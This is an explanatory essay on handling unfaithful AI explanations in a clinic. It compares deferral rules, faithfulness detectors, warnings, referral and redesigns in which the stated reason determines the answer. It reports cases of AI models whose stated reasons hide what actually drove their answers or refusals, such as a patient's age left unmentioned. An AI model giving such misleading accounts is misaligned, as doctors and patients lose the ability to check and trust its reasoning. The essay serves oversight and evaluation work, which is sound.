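|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,600 | 1,800 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Defer flagged cases | 1,660 | 1,720 | 1,840 | 2,380 |
| Defer the 100 least confident | 1,200 | 1,380 | 1,740 | 3,360 |
| Defer if either test says so | 1,388 | 1,442 | 1,550 | 2,036 |
| Defer everything | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

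When false reasons do little harm, the confidence threshold works best alone. Using both tests is best when the harm is 3, and at 12, the lender's figure, no option does better than sending every case to a person. If uncertainty is correlated with unfaithfulness, as Mikriukov and colleagues found, the confidence threshold will remove more of the false reasons and the detector will add less.

With graded scores, the clinic can use one rule for every case. Let e be the chance that the answer is wrong, u the chance that the reason is unfaithful, L the cost of an error and d the full cost of deferring:

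defer when e × L + u × h > d

The rule can also be written as a limit on the chance of error that moves with the reason:

defer when e > (d − u × h) ÷ L

About 54% of flagged cases have unfaithful reasons, so if h = 3, the limit for a flagged case is (2 − 0.54 × 3) ÷ 20, or about 2%. Only about 8% of unflagged cases have unfaithful reasons, and their limit is about 9%. The assistant can therefore answer when its reason is flagged, but only if the answer is very likely to be right. Once h is above about 3.7, the limit for flagged cases falls below zero and the clinic should defer them all.

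In *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) prove a similar result for systems that must avoid both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. The best rule compares a weighted sum of two scores, one for likely error and one for unfamiliarity, with a single threshold. They illustrate this with synthetic data, requiring each system to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. The weighted sum led to errors in 13.3% of the familiar cases it accepted, against 15.7% for the unfamiliarity score alone. The error score alone couldn't meet the requirements. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) describes the best rule for the same problem as a confidence threshold that varies from case to case.

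Adding the two harms works only if they are separate. If a false reason does more damage beside a wrong answer than beside a right one, the clinic needs an extra term for cases with both faults. The clinic also needs a detector whose scores are real probabilities, but current detectors give unstable results. A clinic that can't estimate u for single cases can still sort its past cases into the four groups above and compare the harms.

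### Testing the doubtful reasons and sharing out reviews

The clinic can use the detector to decide which reasons deserve a slower test, such as changing the patient's age and asking again several times, rather than answering or deferring based on the detector alone. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, analyse this arrangement for checking whether answers are correct. They prove that if the quick check gives accurate probabilities, the best policy is to accept answers that score above one threshold, reject those below a lower one, and run the slower check on the rest.

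Applied to reasons, the calculation might go as follows. A slow test costs 0.2 per case and always gives the right result, the chance of a wrong answer is 8%, and h is 3. The clinic defers if the test finds the reason unfaithful and answers otherwise. The average costs are:

answer at once: 0.08 × 20 + 3u = 1.6 + 3u

test first: 0.2 + 2u + 1.6 × (1 − u) = 1.8 + 0.4u

defer at once: 2

So the clinic should answer at once when the chance of an unfaithful reason is below about 8%, run the slow test when it is between 8% and 50%, and defer above that. Without the slow test, it would have to defer every case above 13%. Kiyani and colleagues also run the slow check on a few randomly chosen cases that the quick check has settled. The clinic should do the same, because otherwise it would never discover that its detector had begun to miss a new kind of unfaithful reason.

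Staff time may limit how many cases the clinic can defer. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lets the operator rank several tests by priority and give each a budget. The first test that a response fails determines what happens to it, and the method sets the thresholds from past cases so that each budget holds on average. In the example with h = 3, deferring a low-confidence case saves 4.6 on average, and deferring a confident but flagged case saves 0.8. A cardiologist with time for 150 cases should therefore take the 100 least confident ones first, then the 50 with the most suspicious reasons among the rest.

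Whichever rule the clinic uses, it should record why it deferred each case. O'Neill and Costello criticise methods that decline without distinguishing a model's uncertainty from other grounds for not answering, and using a single weighted sum makes that mistake easy to repeat. If the assistant was unsure about the man over 60, his doctor may need another test. If it was sure but its reason looked false, she should first find out how his age affected the answer.

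## Choosing between a warning, a bare recommendation, a referral and a redesign

In the calculations so far, the assistant could either answer as usual or hand the case to a person. When it says yes to the man over 60 and its explanation leaves out his age, the clinic could also attach a warning, keep the answer and drop the explanation, or redesign the system so that the stated reason determines the answer. General warnings have done little in most experiments. Dropping the explanation does little harm where the doctor can check the answer some other way. Only a redesign can guarantee a true reason, but it may make the answers worse.

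### Warnings

Many assistants display a standing notice that they can make mistakes. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% of the time without it. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The students also followed the advice only about half as much as people usually do in such experiments, so a warning could have made them only a little more cautious.

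*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments on how much people rely on an AI's advice. Participants looked at pictures of tissue from patients with an invented disease and judged whether most of the cells were dark or light. An AI advised them and was always wrong about one kind of sample. In the first experiment, people who had read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong misclassified 13% of those samples, compared with 29% among people who had read nothing about its accuracy. The gap appeared in the second half of the task, as the uninformed group increasingly followed the AI. People who had read the same information in a more reassuring form, that 80% of the recommendations were correct, misclassified 20% of those samples, though the difference between the two wordings could be due to chance.

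A general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes had mixed results. It cut the error rate from about 30% to 17% in the second experiment. In the third, which repeated the second with new participants, the rate was 35% without the warning and 32% with it. People who did the same task without AI got 4% of those samples wrong. More than 80% of the participants with AI advice said they had noticed the AI making mistakes, and their estimates of its error rate were close to the true figure. They already knew what a general warning covers, but not which recommendations to reject.

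Wording an answer to express doubt doesn't reliably work either. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 chatbot replies about symptoms. A reply to someone with a headache and disturbed vision began "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration". Readers rated it as slightly more confident than a flat assurance that heartburn is never dangerous, though they may have been rating how believable the advice was. Disclaimers weren't consistently associated with caution. Depending on the reply, 50% to 89% of readers said they would seek a second opinion when there was a disclaimer, compared with 41% to about 88% when there wasn't. The replies also differed in other ways, so the study can't isolate the effect of a disclaimer.

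A randomised experiment gives better evidence about showing uncertainty as a number or a colour. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the argument, some saw the uncertain words shaded red, and the rest saw no uncertainty information. Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because they took the unshaded words as verified. Scores for each step made people search the web less and follow fewer links. The single score lowered people's confidence in their own answers without making them agree with the AI more. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy.

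Small changes in wording may matter too. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites another study in which medium levels of uncertainty increased trust. Disclaimers might also increase trust. Todkar (2026) surveyed 52 people for *The Transparency Trap* and found that some read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The survey is weak evidence, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.1 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and at only 3.4 when it was in bold type.

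A warning has a better chance if it tells the doctor something she can use. If the clinic has changed the man's age and asked again many times, it can write:

> Yes, heart disease is likely. This answer depends heavily on his age. When only his age was changed, to 45, the assistant said yes in 20% of runs instead of 90%. Its explanation doesn't mention age.

With this warning, a doctor who has already counted the patient's age in her own estimate knows not to count it again. None of these experiments tested a warning this specific, so the clinic would have to try it out. The warning suits cases where the clinic has run the test and the doctor has time to act on the result.

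Warnings stop being useful when they appear regardless of risk. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested DeepSeek R1 on ten invented eye emergencies and found almost no linear relation between how often the model added a disclaimer and how often its answers were potentially harmful. A clinic can look for the same problem in its records by comparing how often warnings accompany right and wrong answers. It should also check whether doctors accept fewer wrong answers when they see a warning.

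### Calling the explanation something else

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, wants to relabel the explanation itself. He argues that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation can describe that process only by luck. He calls such explanations "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. One of his examples is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real.

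A model that explains itself in the same conversation can usually draw on some of the internal activity from processing the patient's record, and Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations are slightly more informative than an outsider's. The claim that models have no access to their own processing is therefore too strong. But Sarkar's practical advice depends only on the weaker claim that readers can't tell which explanations are true.

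His advice is that a system asked for an explanation should reply that "as a language model, I am incapable of explaining my own behaviour". It can then offer arguments for and against its answer, and add that they are not an explanation. For the man over 60, a more cautious version might be:

> I can't reliably report what led to this answer, but some facts bear on it. He is over 60 and one segment of his tracing is flat, which both suggest heart disease. The evidence against it is that his pain is not typical of heart disease and his cholesterol and blood pressure are normal.

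This version is more likely to mention his age, because it asks the model which facts matter medically rather than which ones influenced it. It also shows the doctor the case against the answer. Sarkar supports the proposal with indirect evidence, such as a finding that people reason better when a system frames its explanations as questions, but doesn't test the label.

Doctors might skip the first sentence and read the rest as an ordinary explanation. The clinic can check by asking a few of them afterwards what the assistant based its answer on. If they say it was the flat segment, the label has failed.

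### Giving the answer without the explanation

The clinic could also remove the explanation altogether. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not improve accuracy significantly compared with no explanation. Removing every explanation would have protected these students with little loss of accuracy. However, experienced doctors might benefit more from a good explanation, and the misleading explanations in the trial contained misinformation, whereas a flat segment really can be a sign of heart disease.

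A bare "yes" gives the doctor nothing to check, so the clinic should replace the claim about the assistant's reasoning with evidence about the patient. Sarkar similarly argues that people who use AI to write spreadsheet formulas need to know what the formula does, and that an account of how the model produced it would mostly confuse them. In Sunnie Kim and colleagues' experiment, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), clickable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. A clinic that switches from explanations to sources may therefore lose some of the benefit of good advice.

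For the man over 60, the assistant could write:

> Yes, heart disease is likely. I can't reliably say what led to this answer. Among this clinic's past patients, one in five "yes" answers was wrong. I have attached the tracing and the guideline's table for estimating risk.

The error rate here is invented. The wording gives the share of wrong answers because, in the tissue experiment, that did at least as well as giving the share of right ones. Software can check that a quoted passage appears in the guideline, but it can't easily check that the passage supports the answer. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) note this limitation in an earlier fact-checking system.

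This response is suitable when the doctor can check the answer herself, or when the clinic has measured the assistant's accuracy on similar patients. It isn't suitable for a loan denial or an insurer's refusal to pay for a scan, where the person is entitled to the true reason. It fails if the doctor treats the attached tracing as the assistant's reason, because she may then count the man's age twice, just as she might have with the false explanation. It also fails if she follows the "yes" without looking at the evidence. In that case, the clinic would see doctors signing off without opening the attachments and accepting as many wrong answers as before.

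Doctors may need to learn later whether the assistant was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when told the right answers. The experiment also suggested that they were insensitive to subtler signs of error. A clinic that removes explanations should therefore send its doctors the patients' later test results.

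### Referring the case without steering the reviewer

A reviewer who takes over the case needs the patient's record and the question. She doesn't need the assistant's explanation, and she should not see its answer until she has reached her own. Telling her to ignore them may not be enough. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a finding that language models acting as judges shift their scores towards an earlier score in their prompt, even when told to disregard it. People may do the same. In the Serengeti experiment, seeing the AI's doubtful prediction made participants less accurate.

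The clinic could hand over the case in this order:

1. The reviewer gets the full record, the question and a deadline.
2. She enters her own estimate and the grounds for it.
3. She sees the assistant's answer, along with any tested finding, such as the effect of the man's age.
4. She records whether she changed her mind, and why.

The doubtful explanation goes only to the people who investigate the assistant's faults. The message to the reviewer might be:

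> Please assess this man for heart disease by Thursday. You will see the assistant's answer after you enter yours. The missing answer doesn't mean he is healthy.

The last sentence is there because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have taken a missing score as a "no".

Asking for the reviewer's own estimate first may also limit the assistant's influence. In Kıyak and colleagues' trial, students who had already committed to a diagnosis kept it about 85% of the time, even after reading an argument against it. But the trial had no group that read the advice before deciding, so it can't show that committing first was the reason. A reviewer who sticks to her first opinion will also ignore the assistant when it is right. For a lender, the second step has another use, because the notice to the applicant must state the loan officer's own grounds.

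Referral is the right response when the reviewer is more accurate than the assistant on these cases and has time for them, or when someone must be able to give a true reason. However, the assistant's covering note can mislead the reviewer. If the assistant writes "please review the flat ST segment", it passes on its false reason, and the reviewer may look no further. To detect this, the clinic can randomly choose which cases to send with the assistant's note and which to send with only the record. If reviewers agree with the assistant more often when they see the note, the note is influencing their judgment.

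### Systems in which the reason determines the answer

All these responses leave the assistant's decision process unchanged. A developer can instead build a system that computes the answer from the stated reason. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Qing Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate each question into a mixture of plain language and computer code. Ordinary software then ran the code to get the answer, so the code could not be an explanation made up afterwards to fit it. The method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on most of the ten sets of questions they tried.

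For heart disease, the code might add up points. The points here are invented:

| Fact | Possible points | Man over 60 | Man between 40 and 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 to 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Pain typical of heart disease | 0 or 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat segment | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High cholesterol | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 9 | 4 | 2 |

If the software answers yes at four points or more, it can report:

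> Yes, heart disease is likely. The score is 4 points, which meets the threshold of 4. Being over 60 adds 3 points, and a flat segment adds 1. The software calculated this answer from these points alone.

This reason has to include his age, because the answer would change without it. But Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that how the model writes the code remains opaque. If the assistant wrote a new program for each patient, it could choose points that produced the answer it was already likely to give. The clinic can prevent this by fixing the program in advance and using the model only to read facts from the record. Even then, if the model can see that the patient is over 60, it might be more likely to class his pain as typical. It would be safer to give the model the description of the pain without his age.

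Pavlíček and colleagues apply the idea to fact-checking in a procedure they call a Tribunal. Two model roles propose quotations for and against a claim. Code checks that the quotations are genuine, and another model judges what each one establishes, without seeing which role proposed it or what it was supposed to show. Code then derives the verdict by a fixed rule. For example, a claim counts as refuted if at least one accepted quotation contradicts it and none supports it.

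In a test on 300 real claims with the evidence supplied, a single model with nine billion parameters judged 186 correctly. The Tribunal judged only between 153 and 164 correctly, because it gave no verdict on almost half of the claims. Using the Tribunal's verdict where it had one and the single model's verdict elsewhere gave 195 correct verdicts, practically the same as asking the single model five times and taking the majority (196). Combining the two therefore avoided the loss of accuracy, but there was no guarantee about the reasons for the verdicts on claims that the Tribunal had left open.

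A different redesign replaces the opaque model with one that people can read in full. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued that institutions should do this for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. An explanation that matched the opaque model in every case would make that model unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputed the belief that readable models must be less accurate, at least for records made up of meaningful facts. She cited a short rule based on age, sex and past offences that predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

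The heart-disease record consists of such facts, and the estimate that European guidelines recommend already uses a similar list. For this one question, the clinic may not need a language model to make the decision. A readable model would be harder to build for free-text notes or a request for a treatment plan.

When the input has to be text, a developer can split the work between two models. One reads the record and writes a reason without giving a verdict, and the other reads only that reason and gives a verdict. In 2020, Sarthak Jain and colleagues built a simpler version, in which one model picked out a passage and another classified the text from that passage alone. If the reason for both men was "one segment of the tracing is flat", the second model would have no basis for treating them differently, so age would no longer have a hidden effect.

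But the first model could write "a worrying flat segment" for the older man and "a minor flat segment" for the younger one. The verdict would then depend entirely on the stated reason, but the patient's age would still have influenced that reason without being mentioned. The clinic can detect this by changing only the age and comparing the two reasons. The same test works for the points program, where the patient's age should change neither the description of the pain nor the reading of the tracing.

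Any of these designs suits a narrow question that comes up often, especially where the law requires the true reason. A clinic that buys a finished assistant may be unable to make such changes itself.

### What it can cost to reason first

A much simpler change is to have the model reason before it decides. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) measured the drawbacks this can have. Its model, Qwen3-8B, followed a group conversation and decided at each point whether to speak, for example to correct a factual mistake, or stay silent. The study used 400 cases to compare the original model, which reasoned first, with a version trained to give its decision directly. The score in the first row gives equal weight to performance on moments to speak and moments to stay silent. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

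| | Direct decision, with extra training | Reasoning first, without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Score (1 is perfect) | 0.620 | 0.536 |
| Missed moments to speak | 3 of 38 (8%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Spoke when it should have stayed silent | 100 of 362 (28%) | 84 of 362 (23%) |
| All mistakes | 103 | 106 |

The two versions made almost the same number of mistakes, but of different kinds. If a missed moment had a weight of 20 and a needless remark a weight of 2, as in the earlier example of missed heart disease and false alarms, the direct version's mistakes would total 260 and the reasoning version's 608. If both kinds had the same weight, the totals would be almost equal.

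The extra training makes this an unfair comparison. Without it, the model scored only 0.096 when it decided directly, because it spoke at 99% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Reasoning therefore helped the original model greatly. The trained version's score fell from 0.620 to 0.367 when it had to reason first.

Mendi and Bent also tried to train the reasoning version. Rewarding correct decisions gave a score of 0.520, and adding a reward for depending on the reasoning gave 0.549. Neither score was distinguishable from the original 0.536. Penalising missed moments to speak more heavily cut them to 16%, but the model then spoke at 79% of the moments when it should have stayed silent. So lack of training doesn't seem to explain the whole gap, although a different method might close it. The main training experiments used one small model and synthetic conversations, and only 38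 of the 400 cases were moments to speak.

The reasoning did contribute to the decision. Before the model reasoned, a probe of its hidden states predicted the decision hardly better than a classifier that saw only the conversation (AUROC 0.66 against 0.63). After the reasoning, the probe reached 0.98. But when Mendi and Bent replaced part of the reasoning with neutral filler, much of the decision's apparent dependence on the reasoning came from disrupting the format, and the content had only a modest effect. The original model's stated reason matched the kind of problem in the conversation, out of five kinds, in only 38% of cases. A clinic could accept more missed diagnoses to get visible reasoning and still get a poor explanation of the decision.

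### The reason for declining

When the assistant declines, it also gives a reason, and that reason can be just as false as one given for a recommendation. Suppose it says it can't assess the man over 60 because his tracing is unclear. The doctor repeats the tracing and gets a clear one, but the assistant declines again. If, over many runs, it declines as often with clear tracings as with unclear ones, then the unclear tracing wasn't why it declined, and the patient didn't need the second test.

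A rule that the assistant must decline whenever it lacks a faithful reason doesn't help when the assistant has already declined and can't faithfully explain why. The clinic can get a true reason by having separate software, rather than the model, apply the confidence threshold. The software can then report that the assistant's confidence was 62% and that the clinic requires 80%. That accurately explains why the doctor got no answer, although it doesn't explain why the confidence was low.

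Software can also work out which facts caused a model to decline, if the model is simple enough. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) does this for models that add up weighted facts and decline when the total falls in a middle range. The method finds the smallest set of facts that would have made the model decline whatever the other facts had been.

Suppose the points program says no below 2.5 points, says yes above 5.5 and declines in between. The man over 60 has four points, so it declines. His age contributes three points and his pain none. The tracing and cholesterol could together add anything from zero to two, so his total would always lie between three and five. No single fact is enough to guarantee this. The program can therefore report:

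> I can't say yes or no, because he is over 60 and his pain is not typical of heart disease. I couldn't have given you an answer whatever his tracing and cholesterol showed.

The doctor now knows that repeating the tracing won't help the program decide. A language model has no such list of points, so the clinic has to test the model's reason for declining the same way it tests a reason for an answer, by changing the fact the model cites and asking again.
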